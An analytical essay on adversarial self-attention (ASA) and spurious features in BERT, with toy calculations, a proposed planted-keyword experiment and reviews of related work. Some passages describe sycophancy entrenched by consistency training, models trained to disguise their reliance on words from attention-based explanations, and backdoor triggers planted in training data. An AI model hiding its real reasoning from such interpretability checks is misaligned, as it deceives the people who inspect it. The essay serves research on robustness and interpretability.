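Wu and colleagues want ASA to weaken spurious features, but its training doesn't indicate which features are spurious. The adversary looks for the links whose removal changes the prediction most, and these may be links to "Spielberg" in one review and to "masterpiece" in the next. A model could therefore learn to rely more on the review's opinion when the director's name is hidden, or more on the name when the opinion is hidden.

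The two examples in the ASA paper don't settle the matter, because neither includes a spurious word like "Spielberg". "Smile" is relevant to sentiment, and so are the keywords in the other example, the sarcastic SST-2 line "it has all the excitement of eating oatmeal". In one attention head of BERT's eleventh layer, the plainly trained model gave strong attention to many tokens, and it mislabeled the line. The model trained with ASA concentrated on fewer tokens, mainly "excitement", "eating" and "oatmeal", and labeled it correctly. If attention is a fair guide here, ASA helped the model find better keywords rather than rely on keywords less.

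### One review, two models

Suppose a positive review calls a Spielberg film a masterpiece, and a model scores the review by adding a weight for the name to a weight for the opinion word. Suppose also that hiding all links to a word removes its weight from the sum. The table compares a model that relies more on the name with one that relies more on the opinion word. The last two rows use a different review, which calls a Spielberg film dull, so the opinion word's weight counts negatively.

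| | Relies more on the name | Relies more on the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of name, weight of opinion word | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Plain probability of "positive" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Divergence after hiding the name | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Divergence after hiding the opinion word | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Word the adversary hides | name | opinion word |
| Weight the consistency loss then raises | opinion word | name |
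| Dull film: probability of "positive" at first | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Dull film: the same once both weights are 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the model that relies on the name, the adversary masks "Spielberg". The masked prediction falls to 0.73, and the model can raise it back towards 0.95 only by giving "masterpiece" more weight. Wu and colleagues hope for this effect, and it makes the model less wrong about the dull film. In the model that relies on the opinion, the adversary masks "masterpiece", and training on the same loss increases the weight on the name. That model had classified the dull film correctly, but its prediction is now no better than chance.

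On this review, the consistency loss always strengthens the weaker word. Once the two weights are equal, it no longer strengthens one over the other, so it can reduce a model's dependence on the name but can't remove it. BERT combines words in far more complicated ways, but the example shows that the same training step can help or harm, depending on what the model already relies on.

### When hiding words helps

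Hiding influential words is most likely to help when the model relies more on the spurious word than on the relevant ones. We might expect this early in training, since Du and colleagues report that reading-comprehension models learn shortcuts within the first few iterations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary starts with random parameters and may choose poor masks at first, but they consider this harmless because the learning rate is very low at that stage. The delay may even help ASA, because the model may already be using the shortcut by the time the adversary can find influential links. But if pre-training has made opinion words easy to use, BERT may rely on them more than on the shortcut from the beginning.

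The adversary is also more likely to find spurious words if the relevant evidence is spread over several words while the spurious evidence is in one. Suppose a review has three opinion words, each with a weight of 1, and a name with a weight of 2. Hiding the name lowers the score by 2, while hiding any one opinion word lowers it by 1. The adversary will therefore choose the name, unless τ is low enough to make hiding all three opinion words worthwhile. Wu and colleagues make the related argument that a model can infer a masked clue from the words around it. Short reviews with only one opinion word don't meet this condition, and neither do reviews that spread the spurious evidence over several words, such as the names of the director, the cast and the studio.

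Finally, the training data need some reviews in which the name and the opinion conflict, and the opinion has to be right in most of them. In the example with both weights at 2, the cross-entropy error signal is 0.02 for a review where the two agree and 0.5 for one where they conflict. The conflicting reviews therefore determine which word gains weight next. If the name is right as often as the opinion, as in the example of the two review websites, the labels don't favour either word, and only the model's pre-training can lead it to prefer one.

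### The model's own prediction as the target

The consistency loss can pull the masked prediction towards a wrong answer, as with "the jokes never raise a smile", because its target is the model's own plain prediction. The review of the dull Spielberg film shows how much of the correction from cross-entropy this pull can cancel.

In the model that relies on the name, hiding "Spielberg" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.73 to 0.27. If we treat the plain prediction as a fixed target, cross-entropy raises the weight of "dull" with an error signal of 0.73, and the consistency loss lowers it with a signal of 0.46. Wu and colleagues give the two losses equal weight, so the weight of "dull" still rises, but the consistency loss cancels almost two-thirds of the increase. The consistency loss still helps the model overall if reviews in which the name and the opinion word conflict are rare.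 In 100 reviews like these, five of them with such a conflict, it raises the opinion word's weight by about 21 units on the other 95 and lowers it by about 2 on the five.

Wu and colleagues justify this choice of target by arguing that a pre-trained model's predictions can't be very bad, even after fine-tuning on little data. This is reasonable for average accuracy, but a model that uses a shortcut makes most of its errors on the counterexamples, which are the examples from which it could learn that the shortcut fails.

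ASA could use the correct label as the target for the masked prediction too, as R-Drop does for both of its passes. This would fix the problem with the dull film but would not help the model that relies on the opinion, because after the adversary hides "masterpiece", the correct label still trains that model to predict "positive" from "Spielberg".

### A planted cue in restaurant reviews

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether training a model to agree with itself strengthens a shortcut. The researchers gave language models known faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not, so that a mention of ambiance predicted the label perfectly. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion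 parameters on 2,019 of these reviews and tested them on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

Before consistency training, the models followed the ambiance pattern on an average of 40% of the test reviews. They had therefore only partly adopted the shortcut, even though the training data contained no counterexamples. The reviews' wording also revealed the true sentiment, and the models may have learned to use such wording in pre-training.

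Consistency training had no systematic effect on this shortcut. Reliance on ambiance fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half. Five of the seven methods train a model on new answers it generates, usually after selecting or revising them. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, none of these five changed the average rate by more than 4 percentage points. The "entrenchment" in the title refers mostly to sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs.

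Africa and Mani argue that consistency training suppresses behaviour that changes easily with the input or sampling, and strengthens stable behaviour. They also note that their sycophantic models often answered sycophantically even without a cue in the prompt, so the training targets already contained the fault. Earlier researchers found that consistency training reduced sycophancy, but they started with models whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound. The same reasoning applies to ASA, whose target is only as good as the model's plain prediction.

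The method most like ASA is bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. It starts with a clean prompt and a second version that contains a biasing cue. It trains the model to give the second version the same output probabilities that it gave the clean one. Like ASA, it compares two predictions from the same model, but there are important differences:

- BCT uses no correct labels at this stage, so nothing corrects a bad target. ASA trains on the correct labels throughout.
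- BCT's target comes from a prompt without the cue. ASA's target comes from the full sentence, including any spurious word.
- In BCT, the researchers choose the cue. In ASA, the adversary chooses what to hide.

BCT reduced reliance on ambiance in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 13 points. A similar method that matches internal activations instead of outputs reduced it in only 6 of 20 runs and increased it by almost 10 points on average. Neither result is statistically significant. BCT's apparent gain may come from damage to the models. Across all four faults, models trained with BCT averaged 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while models trained on generated answers averaged about 52%. Guessing scores 25%. A model that can no longer do the task may stop following the ambiance pattern without having learned to judge the food or service.

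Reliance on ambiance fell in nine of ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, a more promising result, but each combination of model and method had only one seed. Overall, the study is evidence that training a model to agree with itself does not reliably remove a planted shortcut. It doesn't show whether ASA would do better, because ASA combines the consistency loss with labels and a different kind of perturbation.

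### What ASA's harder benchmarks test

Wu and colleagues use PAWS-QQP, ANLI and HellaSwag to measure robustness. Whether these are out-of-distribution tests depends on the training data. A model trained on a benchmark's own difficult examples is tested largely in-distribution, however difficult they are. The table shows how much such training matters.

| Benchmark | BERT without the benchmark's training data | BERT with it | Plain BERT-base in the ASA paper |
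|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 33.5 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| ANLI | 19.8 | 50.5 | 48.0 |

The PAWS-QQP figures in the middle columns come from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which used BERT-base. The ANLI figures come from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which used BERT-large and also trained it on other inference data.

Wu and colleagues specify that they trained on only ANLI's own training data when testing on ANLI. To build it, Nie and colleagues asked people to write hypotheses that a model would misclassify. They did this in three rounds, training a stronger model after each of the first two. Every test example was misclassified by a model, while the training data also include examples that were classified correctly. Some test examples come from writers whose work never appears in the training data, and BERT-large scored 46.3% on these, compared with 50.5% on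 the whole test set. ANLI therefore involves some distribution shift, but its training and test examples come from the same collection process. ASA's gain on ANLI shows that it helped BERT learn a difficult dataset, but doesn't show that it overcame a shortcut encouraged by the training data.

Wu and colleagues do not specify the training data for HellaSwag, but they list ordinary fine-tuning settings, including three passes through the data, so they presumably used its own training set. A stronger adversary (τ = 0.3) gave the best score on HellaSwag, while a weaker one (τ = 1.0) was best on DREAM, the ordinary reading-comprehension task. They interpret this as a trade-off between robustness and generalisation. If both tests are largely in-distribution, the result may show only that different tasks need different amounts of masking.

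They don't specify the training data for PAWS-QQP either, but the table supports the earlier conclusion that it included PAWS pairs. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) used PAWS-QQP as an out-of-distribution test, with no PAWS pairs in training, and BERT scored 32.2%. A model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about the same, because 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases.

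PAWS-QQP is still useful for studying word overlap because its construction makes overlap high for both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues used a program to swap words in Quora questions, producing pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people then judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and the researchers kept pairs on which at least four agreed. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) measured the overlap and found it similar for both labels.

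A model can't do well on PAWS by counting shared words, even after training on it. When Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs to the training data, a model that compared only words and two-word phrases improved from 29.0% to 30.0%, while BERT improved by more than 50 points. ASA's gain on PAWS-QQP is therefore good evidence that BERT made better use of word order or sentence structure.

But regularisation could produce the same gain by getting more out of each training example, since Zhang and colleagues found that BERT was still improving when it had used all 11,988 PAWS training pairs. The benchmark is also small, with 677 development pairs and no separate test set. ASA's gain for BERT-base is about 41 pairs, and its 0.3-point gain for DeBERTa-large is only two pairs.

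Wu and colleagues report no results on HANS and no experiment with a planted keyword. Their results give much better support to a general claim about learning difficult tasks than to the specific claim about spurious words.

### An experiment that would decide

A planted keyword would test the specific claim directly, because the researchers would know which word is spurious. One version would use film-review sentences and BERT-base:

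1. Add "seen on a Tuesday" or "seen on a Thursday" to every review in the training and test sets. The day has nothing to do with sentiment, and because every review contains one, odd wording can't explain a difference between tests.
2. In training, put "Tuesday" in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. Use "Thursday" in the rest.
3. Train models with plain attention, random masks and ASA, using several seeds for each. Random masking should use the same losses as ASA and hide about as many links. Plain training should get about twice as many steps, so that all three methods cost roughly the same.
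4. Choose the settings for each method using reviews with the original 90% correlation. Choosing them on reversed data would give a method outside information about the shortcut.
5. Test every model with the original correlation, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed. Also swap the day in each test review and measure how much the prediction changes.

If ASA suppresses spurious words better than random masking does, its accuracy should fall clearly less when the correlation reverses. If its gains are ordinary regularisation, accuracy should fall about equally with both methods. If accuracy falls nearly as much with both as with plain attention, there is a much stronger case for changing the data or the loss. A fourth group of models, trained with the consistency loss but no attention masks, would provide the control missing from Wu and colleagues' experiments.

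The strength of the correlation should vary too. At 100%, there are no counterexamples, so any advantage of ASA would have to come from pre-training or from the mask itself. At 60%, plain BERT would probably rely mainly on opinion words and little on the day. The adversary should then hide the opinion words and, by the reasoning in the two-weight example, ASA would make BERT rely more on the day than plain training does. That result would be the clearest sign that ASA can strengthen a shortcut.

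The researchers should also record how often the adversary hides links to the day, to opinion words and to neutral words such as "the". For comparison, they could train another model with a mask that hides every link from other words to the day. If that model ignored the day but the one trained with ASA did not, the adversary would have hidden the wrong links. If both still relied on the day, hiding the word from attention would not be enough, so a better adversary would not solve the problem.

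## Does hiding a word from attention end the model's reliance on it?

ASA's adversary hides attention links but leaves the words in the input, so information about a word whose links are hidden can still reach the model's prediction by other routes. Even if the adversary always picked spurious words, the model would rely on them less only if it didn't compensate for the missing links.

### Routes around a hidden link

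In BERT, information moves between tokens only through attention, which happens in every layer. In "a smile on your face", preventing CLS from attending to "smile" in all 12 layers of BERT-base blocks 12 direct routes, but information about "smile" can still reach CLS through other words. For example, CLS can attend to "face" after "face" has attended to "smile" in an earlier layer. There are 66 ways to choose the two layers, so the other four words provide 264 of these two-step routes, and there are many longer ones.

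Residual connections can preserve information about "smile" in the vector at "face" from the first layer to the last. A mask that starts in the eighth layer may come too late, because several other vectors may already contain the information.

A small weight can also have a large effect because attention multiplies each weight by a value vector. If one entry in that vector represents positive sentiment, a weight of 0.01 with an entry of 200 contributes 2, the same as a weight of 0.5 with an entry of 4.

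If an adversary hides all links from other tokens to "smile" in every layer, the word has no effect on the masked prediction. But the finished model runs without the adversary's masks, so its reliance on "smile" depends on the parameters it learned in training.

### The debate about attention as explanation

Researchers often explain a prediction by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether those words are responsible for the output, mostly in recurrent networks with a single attention step. They reasoned that, if so, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

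They first compared attention weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average on SST was about 0.35, which means the two measures ranked roughly two-thirds of pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. On the bAbI task that requires two facts, the average was −0.02. The SST average rose to about 0.6 with an encoder that kept each word's vector separate until the attention step. So attention is a better guide to importance when a word's vector contains information about that word alone, which is not true in BERT after the first layer.

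*Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods tend to disagree with one another, so weak agreement between attention and gradients is hard to interpret. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks, however, gradients and the effect of removing a word agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained network's attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the network had given "waste" a large weight. Moving the attention to other words, such as "was", left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

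Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first test but object to the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each review, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Many sets of weights will give the same result, because the network combines the 179 tokens of an average IMDB review into a single number. Some tasks also hardly need attention. With equal weights on every word, F1 on SST fell only from 0.831 to 0.822.

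Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether learned attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. They also trained a second recurrent network to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores with each set of weights.

| Source of the attention weights | SST | IMDB | Diabetes records |
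|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to have different attention | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The ordinary network's weights worked best on all three datasets, so they reflect something about which words matter. The deliberately different weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, but as well as the ordinary weights on a fourth dataset, about anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed part of the original claim, because their second network could match the first one's predictions with very different attention. On SST, the predictions barely changed. An attention map may therefore be informative even if other maps fit the same prediction.

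Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them little attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

−λ log(1 − a)

where a is the total attention on the chosen words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.30 when those words receive 90% of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

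One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography. A recurrent network scored 100% with the pronouns and 63.3% without them, so it depended on them. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, that attention fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent, while accuracy stayed at 100%. In a recurrent network, a neighbouring word's vector can hold information about the pronoun, so the network can attend to that word instead.

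A simpler model had no such route, because its words did not interact before the attention step. Its attention to the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but it still scored 99.2%. Pruthi and colleagues found that models tend to enlarge the vectors of the penalised words when no other route is available. If attention to a word falls from 99.2% to 0.8%, its vector has to be 124 times larger to contribute as much as before.

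Lowering attention sometimes reduced accuracy. When the researchers penalised attention to every word of a film review, leaving only an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence unpenalised, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. The review made up almost half the text, and reliance on that much text is harder to hide than reliance on a few words.

Removing attention after training also has less effect than we might expect. Pruthi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serrano and Smith set a trained model's largest attention weights to zero, and often had to remove a great many before the prediction changed. Combining each weight with its gradient ranked the important words better than the weight alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021).

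Later work has not settled the debate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes research in which attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention weights at the moment of decision did not distinguish failure from success. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't, while attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

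These results further weaken the evidence from ASA's two attention maps. A shift of weight away from "smile" doesn't show that the trained model's prediction depends less on the word. The "oatmeal" map covers one of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, in a layer where every vector already contains information about other words. That map is still some evidence, since Wiegreffe and Pinter found that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. ASA doesn't penalise attention to chosen words, so we can't assume that it disguises reliance as Pruthi and colleagues' penalty did. But its consistency loss trains a model to keep its prediction when attention links are missing, and a model can do this by sending the same keyword's information through the remaining links.

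### Tracing a planted name through GPT-2

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* gives more direct evidence because it intervened inside the model. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews, with one actor's name planted in positive reviews and another's in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. This was enough to create a strong shortcut. Replacing the original actor's name with the one planted in negative reviews cut accuracy on positive test reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. Using the name planted in positive reviews cut accuracy on negative test reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%.

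To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers used a method called path patching:

1. They ran a review containing the planted name and recorded the difference between the scores for the two labels.
2. They replaced the name with a neutral one of the same length and gender, ran the review again, and stored the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer.
3. They ran the first review once more with one component's output swapped for the stored version. A large change in the score difference meant that this component helped to carry the shortcut.

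A few attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect on the label. The most important of these gave more attention to the planted name than to a neutral name, so in this case large attention weights did indicate that the model was using the name. The researchers then traced the input to these heads and found that much of it came from feed-forward layers, especially the first. They conclude that feed-forward layers add information associated with the name to its vector, and that the late heads then move this information to the position where the model predicts the label.

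This route accounts for much, but not all, of the shortcut. In positive reviews, the planted name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points compared with a neutral name. Copying the planted name's effect along this route alone, with the neutral name still in the text, lowered accuracy by 11 points.

Switching off the late heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original actors changed by less than a point. The name associated with negative reviews then had almost no effect, but the other name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points. The researchers warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for those that are switched off.

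Blocking attention at test time can thus remove most of a shortcut without retraining. For ASA to have a lasting effect, training must change either the information that feed-forward layers add to the name or how later heads use that information. No published study appears to have traced a planted name through a model trained with ASA.

The GPT-2 researchers also built a score that would be more useful than an ordinary attention map. For each important head, it multiplies the attention weight on a word by how much the word's vector, after passing through that head, would favour one label over the other, then adds the results across heads. In an invented example, a weight of 0.5 on a vector worth 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector worth 3 scores 0.3, so the second word matters more despite its smaller weight. The score may still credit a word with information from elsewhere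 in the text, because the word's vector in a late layer may contain information gathered from other words.

### Correcting the answer instead of the attention

Another approach leaves attention unchanged and adjusts the scores of the possible answers. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked LLaMA 3.1 8B whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases. They chose diseases for which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. Changing only the gender word still changed the answer in 25.1% of cases overall, and in 53.5% for hypertension.

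Their method applies the model's output layer to the vectors at each layer to see which answer the model favours there. If an early layer and the last one favour the same answer, and the preference has grown enough between them, the method raises that answer's score. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it lowers the score for "yes". Otherwise, including when the two layers disagree, it changes nothing.

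The correction reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. The share rose for two diseases. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender but only 4.9% of the others, although it used no information about which feature was spurious. This is good evidence that the method acts partly on the shortcut. But most of the dependence on gender remained, and the model's parameters did not change.

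In drug-use records, the spurious features were mentions of alcohol and smoking. Removing these mentions changed 31.7% of the model's answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. The effect of such a correction on shortcut reliance evidently varies a great deal with the task.

### Resistance to altered text

Much of the work on attention since ASA concerns attackers who alter a text to fool a model, for example by misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms. A model can resist such attacks and still rely on a spurious feature. A classifier that uses only the name "Spielberg" will give the same answer however an attacker changes the other words. A classifier that ignores the name and uses the words expressing the opinion avoids this shortcut, but a misspelling of "masterpiece" may fool it.

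*Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (Shen, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense against altered text that masks or weakens the tokens receiving the most attention. It works at test time without retraining. The number of affected tokens varies between layers and from run to run, which makes the model harder for an attacker to probe. Combining this method with dropout at test time improved robustness by up to 33% over dropout alone.

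They first examined what attacks do to attention. They took the five tokens with the most attention from each of the last six layers, joined them into a short text and classified it. The model's confidence differed by 0.37 on average between the short texts from altered and original Amazon reviews. Masking a random 10% of the short text from an original review changed the confidence by only 0.19. For toxic posts on Twitter, the figures were 0.53 and 0.006.

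Shen and colleagues then took altered texts that had all fooled the model and replaced their attention weights, in every layer, with those from the original texts, while leaving the altered words in place. The table shows how often the model then gave the right label, for three kinds of attack and three ways of adapting the model to the task. Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning train a small set of added vectors and leave the pre-trained parameters fixed.

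| Way of adapting the model | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.0% | 90.6% | 87.3% |
| Prefix-tuning | 82.6% | 80.7% | 75.8% |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.1% | 95.7% | 100% |

Attention clearly affects the prediction here, whereas Jain and Wallace could often change attention without affecting the prediction. The difference is plausible because Jain and Wallace changed a single attention step, after a recurrent network had already combined information from the words. Shen and colleagues made their change in every layer of a Transformer, including the layers that combine this information.

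The replacement test has two weaknesses as evidence that misplaced attention causes the errors. The restored weights come from the unaltered text, so they may carry information about its label. Predictions on altered texts also tend to be unstable, as Shen and colleagues note, so a small disturbance of any kind might correct some of them. Replacing the weights with those from a different text would show how much of the effect depends on using the original text's weights.

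Neither test involves a spurious feature in ordinary text. Shen and colleagues also report that dynamic attention weakens backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data so that it produces a chosen label. This is closer to the "Spielberg" problem, since the trigger is a shortcut. But masking the most attended tokens could remove "masterpiece" as easily as the name, so the method, like ASA, has difficulty telling relevant words from spurious ones.

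A 2024 LREC-COLING paper tested attacks that disturb self-attention and found models vulnerable to them. It proposed a defence, S-Attend, that trains models with disturbed attention. The aim is again stable predictions under attack, but a model can achieve this while still relying on a spurious word.

### Training attention towards other words

Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, try to correct attention during training. They start from the observation that models attend too much to frequent words such as "better" and "free", even in sarcastic sentences. Their method adds as much random noise as possible to every word's embedding without changing the model's prediction or its representation of the sentence. Words that tolerate little noise count as important. If σ is the amount of noise a word tolerates, its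 target attention weight is

Softmax(1 − σ / σ_max)

where σ_max is the largest amount that any word in the sentence tolerates. For three words that tolerate noise of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the targets are 0.21, 0.35 and 0.44. The method then retrains the model with an extra loss that moves its attention towards these targets.

The formula prevents any word from dominating. The value inside the softmax always lies between 0 and 1, so no target can be more than 2.72 times as large as another. In a 20-word sentence, no word can get more than about 12.5% of the attention.

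Feng and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness for several models, including BERT and DeBERTa. But their method measures a word's importance by the model's own behaviour. They cite an experiment in which 50 planted examples made a sentiment model treat the name "James Bond" as positive. A little noise on the name could change such a model's prediction, so the method would count the name as important and might increase attention to it. ASA would tend to hide the links to that name. The two methods therefore treat an influential word in nearly opposite ways, and neither checks whether the word is relevant.

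MiMu, the 2025 method of Zhao and colleagues, targets several shortcuts at once. They worry that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely more on a strong one. Their method trains two models with the same architecture:

- The source model has an additional penalty on confident wrong predictions, since shortcuts often produce these.
- The target model learns from the correct labels and the source model's predictions. During its training, the method masks random attention positions and aligns the attention at the remaining positions with the source model's.

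Zhao and colleagues tested MiMu on natural language inference, fact verification and image classification, and reported higher out-of-distribution accuracy without a loss on ordinary test data. Testing on out-of-distribution data comes closer to measuring reduced reliance than a synonym attack does, because some correlation between a feature and the label changes. The results also give some support to random masking, but MiMu combines masking with several other changes, so the overall gain doesn't show how much masking contributes. Aligning attention has the limitation Pruthi and colleagues exposed, since two models can attend to the same words and use them differently. If the source model still relies on a shortcut, the target model may also learn it from the source model's predictions.

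### Applying ASA to decoder models

Most current large language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time, but Wu and colleagues tested ASA on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read the whole text at once. No one appears to have tested ASA on a current decoder. Shen and colleagues describe dynamic attention as compatible with decoders. Sakib and colleagues tested their correction on three fairly recent decoders, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, but it does not change attention. The best evidence about attention and a planted cue in a decoder still comes from GPT-2, which is far smaller than current models.

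Decoders use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. In "a smile on your face", this leaves 15 of the 25 attention links open. The words "on", "your" and "face" can attend to "smile", but "a" can't. A name at the start of a review can reach the answer through every word that follows, so an adversary would have to hide more links to isolate it than to isolate a name at the end, which has few words after it.

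ASA would need changes to work with this mask. The adversary could close links but must never open one to a later token. An implementation would also have to keep the first token's link to itself open, because that token can attend to nothing else and the softmax needs at least one open link. Decoders have no CLS token at the front that can attend to the whole text, so the consistency loss would have to compare predictions at the last position, or at every position if the model is generating text.

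ASA is hard to combine with fused attention code, which saves memory and time on long texts by computing the scores, the softmax and the weighted average in one operation, without storing the full attention matrix. ASA's adversary makes a separate decision for every link and needs a gradient for each. Storing one mask per layer at two bytes per entry takes about 6 megabytes for 512 tokens and 12 layers. For 8,192 tokens and 32 layers, it takes about 4.3 gigabytes per text, or half that if the program stores only the links that the causal mask leaves open. Developers would have to give up much of the saving or write special code that computes the masks in small blocks.

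Dynamic attention has a related problem because it ranks tokens by the total attention they receive, and fused attention code normally doesn't output the weights. ASA could save memory by masking only a few layers. The GPT-2 results suggest starting with the late layers, but the heads there carried only one kind of planted name in one small model, and other shortcuts may depend on other heads.
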